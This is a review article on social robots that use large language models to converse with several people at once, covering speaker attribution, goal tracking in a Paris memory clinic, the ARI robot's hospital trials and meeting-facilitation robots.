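# Robots driven by language models and the requests of several people, 2023 to 2026

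## How a robot with a language model hears several people

Social robots talk with people in places such as receptions, hospitals, laboratories and homes. Since 2023, researchers have connected more and more of them to large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to produce the next words of a conversation or a plan. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 86 studies that put an LLM into a physical or simulated robot and tried it with people, and call the research largely exploratory in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*. Abbo, Pinto-Bernal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multi-party open-ended conversation with a social robot* that most demonstrations have had one person talking at a time.

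A robot in a kitchen or waiting room usually has several people around it. A multi-party conversation has more than two participants, here at least two people and a robot. A principal is a person whose instructions and interests the robot ought to serve, and a family's robot has several. It has to work out what each of them wants and decide what to do when those wants conflict.

In an invented example, Ana and Ben share a flat with a robot that has an arm. Ana says "clear the table", and Ben says "leave my papers".

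### From the microphone to the arm

Abbo and colleagues built a system on Furhat, a talking head with a projected face, for two people to use at once. They describe its parts in enough detail to trace the two sentences through it.

An array of microphones picks up Ana's voice, and software estimates the direction it came from. The manufacturer's casing made the direction readings completely inaccurate, so the team took it off. Meanwhile, a camera finds the faces in front of the robot and their positions in the picture. A speech-to-text service then transcribes the speech while people are still talking, and the software keeps the robot's own voice out of the transcript. If the service returns "move my papers" instead of "leave my papers", the mistake is hard to undo because every later step works on the wrong sentence.

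The next step is speaker attribution, which means deciding who said a given sentence. The system tries to do this by voice and by face. Before the conversation, each person reads the same sentence aloud to give the service a voice sample, and the team enrols faces in a similar way. Without stored samples, software can still separate the voices within one recording, but its labels hold only for that conversation, and one person may get two labels. When Ben speaks, the program compares his voice with the samples and checks whose face is where the sound came from. If the voice match indicates Ana but the face match indicates Ben, the system attributes the sentence to Ben, because the team found faces more reliable than voices.

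The robot also needs a rule for when to speak. This one speaks if the last speaker is looking at it, or after a long silence. When Ben says "leave my papers", he may well be talking to Ana, and his words don't identify the addressee, the person or robot he is speaking to. If he looks at Ana and she answers, the robot stays quiet. If both then stay silent for long enough, it speaks, even if no one has asked it anything.

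A program that the team calls the conversation manager then sends the language model the conversation so far, with the speaker's name on each utterance where the software has found one, and a list of the people whose faces the camera recognises. The instructions tell the model to choose whom to address and write a reply. The model was GPT-3.5, the latest available when the team ran the study and a very old one by 2026. It receives only text, so its input would contain nothing about where the papers lie, how many there are, or the coffee cup on top of them.

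The language model returns a reply and the name of the person it is for. Furhat speaks the words, and its gaze and head movements help to show whose turn it is. If Ana breaks in, the robot pauses, and the software stores only the part of the answer that the robot has spoken. If she stops too, the robot carries on from where it left off.

Furhat has no arms. For a robot with arms to deal with the table, the model would also have to return an action plan, a list of steps such as picking up the cups, carrying them to the sink and leaving the papers, and other software would have to turn each step into a movement. Errors could also be harder to correct, because Ben can interrupt a bad sentence but may not notice a bad plan until the robot has put his papers in the recycling.

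### Three ways of writing two people into the input

Much depends on how the software writes Ana's and Ben's words into the model's input. Chat models take a series of messages, each in a slot with a role. The system slot holds the developer's standing instructions, the user slot holds what the person says, and the assistant slot holds the model's own replies. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, a benchmark study of text models with no robot in it, set out three formats, which look like this for the two sentences:

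| Format | Slots | Where the sentences go |
|---|---|---|
| One user | system, user, assistant | "Clear the table. Leave my papers." in the user slot, without names |
| Several users, flattened | system, user, assistant | "Ana: clear the table; Ben: leave my papers" in the user slot |
| A slot for each user | system, Ana, Ben, assistant | Each sentence in its speaker's own slot |

In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024) tested a robot that talked with one person at a time, so it did not have to tell speakers apart. Each of the 32 participants talked with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Google's speech-to-text service transcribed Pepper's recordings, a GPT-3.5 model generated an answer, and Pepper spoke it. The team counted wrong transcriptions and interruptions by the robot as failures.

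If Ana asks a robot to clear the table and Ben asks it to leave his papers, a language model that receives their words without speaker labels gets "Clear the table. Leave my papers." This reads like a sensible request from one person. The input doesn't show that Ana and Ben disagree, or whose papers "my" refers to.

Flattening means writing several people's words into the single user slot. Yang and colleagues had to do this because the interfaces they evaluated offered no separate roles for several end users. They put the names into the text in three styles, using the word "says", a colon, or XML tags (labels in angle brackets around each person's words). If the names are correct, flattening preserves much of the information, such as whose papers they are (Ben's). But a name inside the slot is only text. If Ana tells the robot "Ben says it's fine", Ben's name appears before words he may never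 have spoken, and nothing outside the text confirms that he said them.

The single slot also comes from how developers train these models. Yang and colleagues point out that the example conversations that teach a model to follow instructions normally have one user, and that later training on human preferences typically reduces those preferences to one score. They argue that the resulting model does not explicitly represent Ana's wishes as distinct from Ben's, and that when the two clash it may favour the more assertive wording or the role that appears most often. This causal explanation is plausible, but they could not test the format with a slot for each user, so how much it would help is unknown.

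When the software fails to identify a speaker, the model can infer the missing information, according to Abbo and colleagues. That should work if Ben was complaining about his tax forms a minute earlier, but two sentences without context leave very little to infer from. A wrong name probably does more damage, because nothing in the input marks it as doubtful. If the software swaps the two labels, the input shows Ben asking for a clear table and Ana asking for her papers to be left alone. The robot might then take Ben's papers away with his apparent consent and assure Ana that hers are safe. The mistake also disrupts goal tracking, which means keeping a record of what each person wants and whether it has been met, because the swapped goals stay in the conversation history and later replies build on them.

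### Four situations

Even with a perfect transcript, what the robot should do depends on how the requests relate to each other.

They may be compatible. Ana says "clear the table", Ben says "water the plants", and the robot does both in whichever order it likes.

Two people's requests may compete for the robot's time. If Ben wants his glasses while a one-armed robot is carrying Ana's cups, both will get what they asked for, but one will have to wait. *Two People Walk Into a Bar* (Foster, Gaschler and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with a robot bartender. One customer orders a cider, and then a second walks up. In the rude version, the robot takes the second customer's order at once and serves that customer first. In the polite version, it says "One moment, please", serves the cider, thanks the second customer for waiting and then takes the order. Both customers get their drinks in either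 version.

Contradictory requests offer no such way out. Ana needs the whole table bare, and Ben wants his papers to stay exactly where they are. No order of work satisfies both, so one of them gives way, or the robot asks them to settle it, or it does nothing. (The two sentences as first spoken are milder. If Ana only needs room for two plates, the robot can clear around the papers, though it would have to ask her to find that out.)

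In simplified form, Yang and colleagues' formula says that the system should pick the permitted action $a$ with the largest value of $\sum_i w_i U_i(a)$, where $U_i(a)$ measures how well the action serves person $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight given to that person's interests. When requests are compatible, one course of action is best for everybody and the weights make no difference. But if clearing the table is worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben, and leaving the papers there is worth 0 to Ana and 1 to Ben, the robot should clear the table exactly when $w_{Ana}$ is larger than $w_{Ben}$. The formula takes these weights from outside the model, and nobody in the flat has supplied any.

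Finally, a request can affect someone who has asked for nothing. For example, Ana, alone in the kitchen, might tell the robot to "throw out everything on the table" when the papers there are Ben's, or ask what Ben told it yesterday. Only Ana has made a request, so a robot that checks only for clashing requests will find no conflict and go ahead.

What follows is mainly about requests that contradict each other and requests that disadvantage someone else. Well before 2023, designers had made some progress on handling requests that compete for a robot's time.

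### Two robots with hand-built rules

Foster and colleagues' bartender had two arms, a talking head and a choice of water, juice or Coke. A Microsoft Kinect sensor picked up speech, and a fixed grammar limited the sentences that the recogniser could accept, so a question such as "what time is it" would probably score too low to be processed. The team wrote the other rules by hand. The system treated a person close to the bar and turned towards the bartender as wanting attention, and it used the direction of the sound and the tracked positions of the customers to work out who was speaking. A planner then chose a sequence from eight actions, including greeting, asking for an order, serving and telling someone to wait, with the goal of serving every customer it had on record. Thirty-one people tried the robot alone, with a bystander, and alongside a second customer who was working with the team.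 Of the 109 customers whom the system judged to need attention, 104 got a drink. However, when two customers came together, the system recognised that the second wanted service in only 16 of 31 trials. Including the customers it missed, 104 of 124, or 84%, got a drink. Participants gave the two-customer round an average of 4.2 out of 10, against about 6.6 for each of the others. The test was also easier because the second customer never tried to speak at the same time as the participant. Neither the grammar nor the list of actions covered a customer objecting to someone else's order.

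Ten years later, Moujahid, Hastie and Lemon (2022), in *Multi-party Interaction with a Robot Receptionist*, studied a setting where people may enter or leave at any time. They used a Furhat robot, whose software is described in *Demonstration of a Robot Receptionist with Multi-party Situated Interaction* (Moujahid, Wilson and colleagues, 2022). It included a module for analysing the scene, a dialogue manager and a set of engagement policies, which govern how the robot uses its gaze, head and voice to share out turns. The team compared four policies through an online survey. Respondents rated the robot as more intelligent and conscious when it reacted to a newcomer with its eyes or head, but it had to combine words and movement to come across as polite and aware of social norms. The survey measured impressions of how a robot divides its attention, which is again a matter of people competing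 for its time.

### What the language model changed

With an LLM, designers no longer had to write the grammar. Abbo and colleagues explain that a system need not model in advance what people might say, because the LLM uses its training data to fill the gaps. If Ben says "not those, they're for the tax office", the model will probably answer sensibly even though no programmer foresaw the sentence. In Abbo and colleagues' system, one model interprets the conversation, chooses the addressee and words the reply.

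The Furhat system still needs a microphone array and a camera to tell who is talking, and it still uses a fixed rule based on gaze and silence to decide when to speak. The team acknowledges that silence is a poor signal that a turn has ended, because the pauses within one person's turn are often longer than the pauses between speakers. They relied on people looking at the robot to hand over the turn.

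LLMs also made it harder to see why a robot puts one person's request first. The bartender's rules were crude, but an engineer could read them and see why the second customer had to wait. When an LLM answers Ana and Ben, there may be no line of code that states whose request counts for more. The outcome depends on the training and the prompt, and perhaps on who spoke last, so the practical way to find out is to test the system on many conversations. Researchers first had to obtain those conversations. *Data Collection for Multi-party Task-based Dialogue in Social Robotics*, a paper from Heriot-Watt University, reported that conversational robots largely could not tell speakers apart or identify who was being addressed, and that no corpus (a collection of conversations for research) existed for testing whether a system can follow several people's separate or shared goals.

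## 2023: Working out whose goal is whose in hospital conversations

The Heriot-Watt researchers recorded the missing corpus themselves in the memory clinic of a Paris hospital. *Multi-party Goal Tracking with LLMs* (Addlesee, Sieińska and colleagues, 2023) describes the 29 conversations, 774 turns in all. Each was between a patient, a companion (usually a relative) and ARI, a humanoid robot from PAL Robotics.

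An operator, not a language model, picked each of ARI's answers from a list of 31, which included directions and other task answers as well as "yes", "please" and "I don't know". Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz set-up and use it when they need data to design a system that doesn't exist yet.

The team gave each participant one or two goals to pursue with ARI. *Data Collection for Multi-party Task-based Dialogue in Social Robotics* explains that scripted role-play tends to produce unrealistic talk, and that people with different goals and information have a reason to speak to each other as well as to the robot. The team presented the goals as pictograms because someone who reads "latte" on a card will probably say "latte". When shown a picture of a hot drink, some participants asked for coffee and others for hot chocolate or herbal tea. In some sessions both people got the same goals,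 because the team wanted examples of a pair pursuing something together.

A professional then translated the French into English, and the team removed identifying details. The models in the later experiments therefore worked on clean text, without the speech recognition errors a robot would make in a waiting room.

### Goals with owners

A system that serves one person can keep a list of what "the user" wants, but the hospital recordings show why such a list fails for two. People share goals, as when someone says "we" are looking for the bathrooms. Addlesee and colleagues compare this with a barista who has to work out whether two people at the counter are together, since it would be odd to ask strangers whether they are paying together. People also answer each other. One participant asked what time their appointment was, and the other replied before ARI could, so the robot no longer needed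 to answer and would have sounded foolish repeating the time. People also speak for each other. One companion told ARI that the person with them, who had not spoken, found the robot intimidating and wanted to know where to eat.

The team's notation therefore gives each goal an owner and a status. `G` means a goal has come up, `AG` that someone has answered it, and `CG` that someone has explicitly closed it. One sentence can open several goals. For example, "I'm hungry but need the toilet first" opens two.

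A short exchange about coffee is an example of a correct record. One visitor (U1) greets ARI, says "we'd like a coffee" and asks where to go. ARI directs the pair to the building behind them, and the other visitor (U2) says thank you.

| What happens | Goal annotation | State of the record |
|---|---|---|
| U1 asks where the two of them can get coffee | `G(U1+U2, drink(coffee))` | One open goal with two owners |
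| ARI gives directions | `AG(U1+U2, drink(coffee))` | The same goal, answered but still open |
| U2 thanks ARI | `CG(U1+U2, drink(coffee))` | Closed for both |

The word "we" makes U2 an owner of the goal in the first step, although only U1 has spoken. ARI's directions then count as an answer to both, so the robot doesn't need to repeat them. In the last step, U2 closes the goal for both of them by saying thank you. If the software had opened the goal for U1 alone, U2's thanks would not have closed it, and the robot might have kept trying to get U1 to the café. Many people never say thank you, and the annotators marked only explicit closings. The team suggests that a robot could treat an answered goal as closed if nobody reopens it within, say, three turns.

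When U1 says that a friend is intimidated and asks where they can eat, the correct entry is `G(U2, eat())`. A program that assigns every goal to whoever voiced it would get this wrong and the coffee example only half right.

The annotators also labelled each sentence's intent (what it does) and slots (the details that go with it). If ARI asks "Are you hungry?" and someone says "yes", the intent is just an affirmation, but the answer also establishes the goal of eating.

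### Three ways of filling in the record

To test a model on the corpus, the team replaced the annotations in a random stretch of each conversation with placeholders and had the model fill them in. The model received the words, the correct speaker labels and the turns on both sides of the stretch. A robot's job is harder, because it must work out the speaker labels itself and can't see what people will say next. In the team's example, the model could read the following turn with its annotation attached.

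The team compared three methods, each in a zero-shot setting, with no annotated conversations to learn from, and in a few-shot setting, with some.

The first method was to fine-tune T5-Large, which means continuing its training, on 20%, 50% or 80% of the annotated corpus. T5-Large is a general language model trained partly to restore missing words in passages of text, a task quite close to filling in placeholders.

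Microsoft had already trained DialogLED, its model for conversations among several people, on five tasks: guessing a hidden speaker, rejoining a turn split in two, separating merged turns, restoring hidden words, and putting shuffled turns back in order. The Heriot-Watt team also trained it to guess hidden goal annotations and hidden intents.

OpenAI offered no way to retrain GPT-3.5-turbo at that time, so for this model the team could only vary the prompt. The prompt could hold 4,096 tokens (word fragments), which left room for 7% of the corpus, or about two conversations. They wrote six versions:

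- a basic instruction
- a more specific instruction
- the guidelines that a human annotator would receive
- a story, which opened with "There once was a conversation"
- a role-play, in which the model was a helpful assistant listening in
- a reasoning prompt, which took an invented remark about needing the toilet and explained step by step why each annotation followed

The marking was strict because each mark covered a whole conversation. An output was "exact" only if every placeholder matched the human annotation, ignoring differences between singular and plural. It was "correct" if every placeholder was broadly right, such as "hot drink" for coffee, and "partial" if at least 60% were right. Agreement between the human markers was 0.765 for goals and 0.771 for intents, a little under the team's target of 0.8. The team attributes the shortfall to the loose definition of "correct".

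### The scores

T5 scored zero on every measure, on both tasks, with every amount of training. DialogLED did slightly better. Trained on 80% of the corpus, it got 20% of conversations partially right on goals and none fully right. On intents it reached 13.33% correct and 46.67% partial. (With half the corpus, its reported goal scores are 2.38% correct and 1.19% partial. A fully correct conversation should also count as partially correct, so one of those numbers is probably a slip.)

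GPT-3.5-turbo, with far fewer examples, beat both by a wide margin. These are its goal-tracking scores, as percentages of conversations:

| Prompt | Correct, no examples | Partial, no examples | Exact, 7% of corpus | Correct, 7% of corpus | Partial, 7% of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.45 | 31.03 | 11.59 | 30.43 | 86.96 |
| Specific | 3.45 | 24.14 | 20.29 | 43.48 | 92.75 |
| Annotation guidelines | 6.90 | 44.83 | 14.49 | 28.99 | 82.61 |
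| Story | 0 | 0 | 17.39 | 36.23 | 86.96 |
| Role-play | 0 | 6.90 | 18.84 | 46.38 | 92.75 |
| Reasoning | 34.48 | 79.31 | 27.54 | 62.32 | 94.20 |

The reasoning prompt with examples produced correct intents for 69.57% of conversations, exact intents for 37.68%, and at least partially correct intents for all of them. GPT-3.5-turbo with examples did better than the other models by a statistically significant margin.

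The scores are not precise to two decimal places. A score of 62.32% matches 43 successes in 69 attempts, which would be three runs over about 23 test conversations. The reported spread of 9.5 points either way is roughly two conversations per run. The lead over T5 and DialogLED is reliable, but I wouldn't put much trust in the ranking of the prompts below the top one.

The "no examples" label also makes the reasoning prompt's result look more impressive than it is, because the prompt contained one invented worked example. It may have done better partly because it showed the model the notation, which the basic prompt never explained. The notation can't explain the whole advantage, though, because the prompt with the annotation guidelines explained it too and reached only 6.90%.

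### What went wrong

Without training, T5 produced nonsense. As it was trained on more of the corpus, it learned to leave the dialogue unchanged and fill each gap with text in the form of an annotation, but the annotations were all wrong. DialogLED learned the format faster but produced nonsensical goals such as `G(U2, eat(ticket))`. It often mislabelled whether a goal was shared, and it marked goals as closed too early.

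GPT-3.5-turbo made different errors. Without examples in the prompt, it frequently rearranged the dialogue. With the role-play prompt, it listed goals person by person instead of turn by turn, as the task required. With the story prompt, it added fictitious turns and reworded or deleted real ones, perhaps because stories are usually made up. With the reasoning prompt and no examples, it often misidentified shared goals. When labelling intents without examples, it tended to give each turn only one label, so it marked "Hello ARI, where is the café?" as a greeting and missed the question.

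Even in the few-shot setting, only the story prompt ever assigned a goal to someone other than the speaker. The reasoning prompt had the best overall score, 62.32%, but never did this. Addlesee and colleagues suspect that the corpus held too few such cases for the model to learn from. These cases are one of the three things that set these conversations apart from one-to-one talk, but they are so rare that failing on all of them lowers the overall score only slightly.

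Some of the models also mistook a suggestion for a request when one person asked another, "do you want to go to the toilet?" A real robot that made this mistake might start giving directions to the person who asked, while the other person was still deciding whether to go.

The team didn't think any of this was ready for patients. GPT-3.5-turbo ran on outside servers, and the recordings could contain identifiable or sensitive details, so they ruled it out for the clinic and later built a hospital robot with a different model. Researchers and hospital staff attended the recording sessions to correct any false statement quickly. The team also points out that people with dementia pause more often and for longer mid-sentence while they search for words. A robot that takes a long silence as its cue to speak, as the Furhat system of Abbo and colleagues does, could interrupt them.

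### Newer models and a second speaker

These results are from 2023 and don't show what language models can do in 2026. Models are no longer limited to two example conversations. If 7% of the corpus nearly filled 4,096 tokens, the whole corpus would take up fewer than 60,000, which current models can process at once. Addlesee and colleagues released their annotated data and code, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the hospital test with a newer model.

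The closest later test uses only text. In *Beyond Single-User Dialogue*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) started from MultiWOZ, a standard collection of conversations in which one user books hotels, trains and the like. They used a language model to write a second user's remarks and insert them into the dialogues, and a model to check that each remark introduced no false goal details. They dropped any remark that failed the check three times. The first user's goal stayed the same throughout, so any loss of accuracy came from the second user's remarks. They measured joint goal accuracy, the percentage of turns at which the tested model's entire record of the request is right.

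| Model | Accuracy with one user (%) | Change with a second user (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.82 | −3.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.08 | −3.26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.26 | −2.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.52 | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.96 | −1.06 |

Song and colleagues call the drop significant and expect realistic conversations to be harder still. All five models lost accuracy, but the drop was small next to the errors they made with a single user. The largest fall was 7.1 points, for GPT-4o on train bookings. In some of the errors, the second person's words led the model to record the wrong value. All five models are old by now, so the test brings the evidence closer to the present but does not cover current models.

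The records in this test also don't show which user wanted what. The second user contributes, but there is only one set of wishes to track. *Multi-User MultiWOZ* (Song and colleagues, 2023) shares this feature by design. It replaced each user sentence in the original dataset with a short chat between two people that leads to the same request. A model then rewrote the chat as one short query for a system built for a single user, which improved tracking substantially. This suits two friends who have settled on a restaurant, but it flattens the conversation completely, so the query no longer shows which friend wanted what. Song and colleagues acknowledge that two users might disagree about a restaurant's location or cuisine and that their method doesn't model this.

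### A robot in a meeting

The work described so far assumed that the speaker labels were right. *Improving Multiparty Interactions with a Robot Using Large Language Models* (Murali, Steenstra and colleagues, 2023) concerns speaker diarisation, which means dividing a recording or transcript according to who said what. Addlesee and colleagues drew on it for a plan in which GPT-4 would first correct the speaker labels, then track the goals and finally write the robot's reply.

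*Fast Multi-Party Open-Ended Conversation with a Social Robot* (2025) describes the robot of Murali and colleagues as a facilitator for groups making a decision. According to the paper, the robot handled diarisation and monitored engagement but took no active part in the discussion. Groups with the robot became more confident and stayed on target better. These second-hand results describe how the meetings went. They don't show whether the model attributed each sentence to the right person, since a group can feel more confident either way.

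Shamekhi, one of Murali's co-authors, had already built several meeting robots. Her doctoral thesis, *Conversational Agents for Automated Group Meeting Facilitation*, describes three studies, two of which are relevant to how a robot deals with people who want different things.

In one study, 20 pairs of people reviewed six résumés to choose whom to hire. Some pairs had a fully automatic robot and the rest had written instructions. All pairs recorded on a tablet which candidates they had kept or dropped. The robot measured how long each person spoke and nudged the quieter one. Participants in 90% of the groups praised it for balancing the conversation. The difference between the two conditions in satisfaction with the team and the decision just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

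The other study tested two ways for a robot to respond to disagreement. Twenty-six people imagined that their plane had crashed in the woods in January and ranked ten salvaged items by their value for survival. An operator controlled the robot. When two people disagreed, the passive version remarked that they seemed to have different ideas and suggested that they work it out. The active version had them repeat each other's position, go over the pros and cons, look at alternatives and check whether they now agreed. Participants followed these instructions every time, but the two versions didn't differ significantly in the quality of the rankings or the number of disagreements. People also found the active robot less friendly and less trustworthy.

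The robot did not say which item should rank higher in either version. Shamekhi also trained software to spot disagreement in transcripts of recorded meetings, and the best model classified 78% of test cases correctly when choosing between only two labels. These robots could be told that two people disagreed, and might eventually have detected it themselves, but the people still had to decide.

### From tracking goals to choosing between them

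Addlesee and colleagues argue that a system which only learns who says what to whom has no incentive to help anybody and can at best imitate a good conversation. Tracking goals gives it something to achieve. I think they are right, but nearly all their examples are requests for information that don't conflict. For example, ARI can tell U1 where the café is and then tell U2 how to find room 17.

*Building for speech*, a later discussion of audio in social robots, mentions both shared and conflicting goals as a difficulty of talking with groups. The hospital notation can record the goals in such a conflict. For Ana and Ben's kitchen, it would list `G(Ana, clear(table))` and `G(Ben, leave(papers))`, two open goals with the right owners. But it can't record that meeting one goal defeats the other, or whose goal matters more. In Yang and colleagues' formula, an accurate record helps to estimate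 how well an action serves Ana and how well it serves Ben, but it doesn't supply the weights. A model could therefore score 100% on goal tracking while the robot had no way to decide what to do about the table.

The record is still useful because it lets a robot check whether its plan would conflict with Ben's open goal about his papers, and ask, before it moves anything. The robot can't do this if it has merged the two requests into one.

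The notation also shares a weakness with flattened text, in which Ana can attribute words to Ben that he never spoke. When someone says "My wife would love a coffee", the notation records the goal as the wife's, as if she had asked for it herself. If a man at the memory clinic said that his mother didn't want to see the doctor today, a robot using only this record couldn't tell that it should ask her.

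## 2023 to 2024: The first working systems in clinics and receptions

The first robot the Heriot-Watt team tried in the Paris memory clinic answered every turn it heard. Patients usually came with a companion, so it interrupted whenever the two spoke to each other. *Multi-party Multimodal Conversations Between Patients, Their Companions, and a Social Robot* (Addlesee, Cherakara and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, which connected the robot ARI to a language model and could choose to say nothing. The work was part of SPRING, an EU project on social robots for busy public places. *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare* (Alameda-Pineda, Addlesee and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of ARI's software and the trials with patients.

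### Telling the patient from the companion

ARI has four microphones on its chest and cameras in its head, chest and back. The software estimated where a speaker stood from the slight difference in when the voice reached two of the microphones. A tracker followed each person's body through the camera picture. Other programs could separate two overlapping voices and turn each into a signature of 192 numbers, which they compared with those already stored.

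A module called the person manager grouped these clues by person. If a face had an 80% chance of belonging to one visitor and a 20% chance of belonging to the other, the program kept both possibilities open and looked for the most likely overall combination of faces, bodies and voices. For ethical reasons the team didn't match faces to photographs of patients, so the visitors stayed anonymous.

This part of ARI could tell two people apart, but it allowed for at most two people speaking at once and didn't listen while ARI was talking. The team still switched by hand between the program for one voice in a noisy room and the program for two overlapping voices.

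It is less clear how much of this reached the language model. Addlesee and colleagues describe no component that labels each sentence with its speaker, and they mention speaker diarisation only as a safeguard for a future deployment. One of their examples, from a quiz, shows why the label matters. Someone says "I think it is London", and the next turn is "Yeah... London". If a second person said it, the two agree and the robot can take London as their answer, but if the same person said it, the other player may not have spoken yet.

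The team also reset the system between participants, so that nobody could mislead the next visitor by giving it false information. A reset can't protect two people in the same session from each other's false information. If a companion tells ARI that the café is closed, that sentence stays in the history the model uses to answer the patient.

### Deciding when to stay quiet

When one visitor at the clinic asked about an appointment and the other answered, the robot ARI's best response was to stay quiet. It couldn't have answered anyway, because the team had kept patients' schedules out of the system to avoid confusing anyone. But you can't tell from the words "What time is my appointment?" whom the visitor was asking.

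ARI's software used Vicuna-13b-v1.5, an openly available language model, to judge whether a speaker was addressing the robot or the other person. The software gave the model the conversation so far and the latest turn. To test this step, the team took real conversations from the hospital and had people mark whom each turn was addressed to and whether the speaker was looking at ARI.

Given only the words, Vicuna correctly judged whether a turn was meant for the robot ARI 53.35% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. It recognised only 31% of the turns meant for ARI. When the prompt also stated whether the speaker was looking at ARI, accuracy rose to 85.40%, and Vicuna recognised 91% of those turns.

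Those figures seem to rest on gaze labels that people made from video, whereas a live robot needs a program to detect gaze. Addlesee and colleagues say that such a program supplied their system with gaze data. Alameda-Pineda and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with theirs, write that they had not yet been able to use the gaze module's output in the hospital. The robot that patients met may therefore have judged less accurately than the 85.40% figure suggests. The question also offered only two possible addressees, which suits a patient with one companion but not a family of four.

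The software also had to handle unfinished sentences. *You have interrupted me again!*, a paper on making voice assistants easier for people with dementia to use, explains that a human listener who hears someone stop mid-sentence can wait, suggest an ending, or ask a short question to draw out the rest. ARI's system took the third approach, using Vicuna to check whether the turn was complete and, if it wasn't, to write a question. In the team's example, someone says "Name a song by..." and stops. ARI asks "By who?", the person says "Queen", and ARI names "Bohemian Rhapsody".

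Annotators had written 12 such questions for each of 250 sentences cut off midway. In 87.0% of cases, Vicuna's question contained a word such as "who" or "where" that at least one annotator had also used, against 97.6% for GPT-4 with the same prompt. Only a fifth of its questions had the short form of "By who?", however. Two thirds were full sentences, which people wrote less than 4% of the time. The test used single sentences with no second person present. In the clinic, the listener most likely to suggest an ending is the companion, and a robot that quickly asks "By who?" may get in first. (If the companion supplies "Queen", the software would also need to recognise that one person has finished another's sentence.)

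### The hospital's facts and the model that used them

Once the software determined that ARI should answer, it gave Vicuna a prompt with information about the hospital, such as directions and the café menu. The prompt also stated that the robot was not qualified to give medical advice and had no access to patients' records. Leaving out the records also prevented ARI from revealing one visitor's medical details to another.

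The team tested the old and new systems on questions about the hospital, some invented and some from real patients. The share of missing or wrong answers fell from 29.2% to 11.5%. (They give the number of questions as 100, but neither percentage is then a whole number of questions. Both would fit 96 questions, with 28 and 11 errors.)

Vicuna was the best model Addlesee and colleagues tried that fitted their own machines. They call GPT-4 outstanding if privacy is no concern, but their privacy objection to GPT-3.5 ruled out GPT-4 too. For sensitive settings with enough hardware, they prefer the larger Llama-2-70b-chat.

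The model ran "locally" in the sense that it ran on a server belonging to one of the project's partners, which received the text of the conversation over a secured mobile connection. Images and sound went over Wi-Fi to a computer dedicated to the experiments. *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the model as working offline. In each account, the project controlled the model and the data.

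*A GPT-reinforced social robot for patient communication* describes a Furhat robot that talked with one patient at a time about osteoarthritis. The Dutch hospital involved accepted the use of outside services, Microsoft's speech recognition and GPT-3.5. To limit invented answers, the robot's developers restricted it to websites that the hospital's rheumatology department had approved.

Vicuna also chose ARI's gestures while writing its answer. The robot could look at the person it was addressing, point when giving directions, and use its arm to invite someone to speak. On 110 responses, the chosen gesture label matched the one people had chosen 86% of the time. The test did not measure whether ARI turned to the right visitor, which could show whom a "you" refers to. ARI made no gestures while it listened, because the noise of its motors drowned out speech.

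### The invented advice to fast

In another of the team's examples, a visitor says "We are hungry". ARI answers that the café is through the door on the left, and adds that they should fast before their visit. The prompt included the directions but did not mention fasting. Addlesee and colleagues credit this example and the "By who?" exchange to Addlesee's doctoral thesis, *Incremental multi-party conversational AI for people with dementia*. The question about the appointment comes from the clinic's visitors.

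Addlesee (2024), in *Grounding LLMs to In-prompt Instructions*, explains that facts in a prompt can conflict with what a model learned in training, and that the resulting errors can harm vulnerable people. Hospitals often ask patients to fast, so an invented sentence about fasting is believable.

A false instruction to fast probably does more damage when two people hear it than when one does. The visitor said "we", so ARI's answer goes to both, and "you" doesn't make clear which of them should go without food. Even where fasting was necessary, it would apply to the patient and not to a daughter who had come along. The daughter is also likely to be the one who remembers instructions and buys the sandwich. If she believes the robot, a patient who says that nobody mentioned fasting has to argue with both of them, and in a memory clinic she may put his objection down to forgetfulness. A companion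 who has read the appointment letter could correct the mistake, but ARI won't hear her if she speaks while it is still talking. All this is conjecture, because none of ARI's evaluations tested how pairs react to a false instruction.

To reduce such errors, the team put the hospital information in the prompt in quotation marks, attributed it to a made-up person called Jodie W. Jenkins, and asked the model to answer according to her. They tested this with 50 questions about a fictitious hospital, which no model could have read about in training. Vicuna, the model patients talked to, improved from 70% to 74%, or two more correct answers, so about a quarter of its answers were still wrong. Its accuracy fell to 56% when the prompt named Wikipedia as the source and to 52% when it named the insurer UnitedHealth. Other models gained more from the made-up name, with Llama-2-70b-chat going from 64%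 to 82%. As in the earlier recording sessions, the staff in the room were the main protection against wrong answers.

### What the hospital trials measured

The hospital deployment that Addlesee and colleagues describe consisted of research sessions with volunteers. Under the ethics approval, the robot had to stay out of the main waiting room so that patients who didn't want to meet it would not feel unwelcome. Participants met ARI in a side room of under 20 square metres for five to ten minutes, with two researchers present. All participants had signed consent forms, so ARI never had to work out whether a passer-by wanted its attention. Blavette and colleagues describe the trials as precommercial and exploratory.

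Ninety-seven people (65 patients and 32 relatives or friends) rated how acceptable and how usable the robot was, in three waves with different participants. The first wave used the old dialogue system, the second introduced Vicuna, and the third refined it. The last column gives the score expected of a product ready for sale.

| | May–July 2023 | Sept.–Dec. 2023 | March–May 2024 | Product threshold |
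|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 43 | 40 | |
| Acceptability (out of 30) | 15.4 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 25.81 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 47.9 | 57.4 | 69.3 | 72 |

Both scores rose significantly but ended below the threshold. The language model probably accounts for some of the increase, but the second wave also had better speech recognition and a module that matched voices to people.

In a second study, *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot*, Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (2025) coded video of 28 patients from the first two waves to assess the robot's responses. Each exchange began when the patient spoke and ended when ARI responded or failed to. ARI gave a relevant and coherent answer in 9 of 36 exchanges before the change and 70 of 94 after it. This is the clearest evidence that the new system worked better, although the two groups of patients were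 different and ARI received other updates at the same time.

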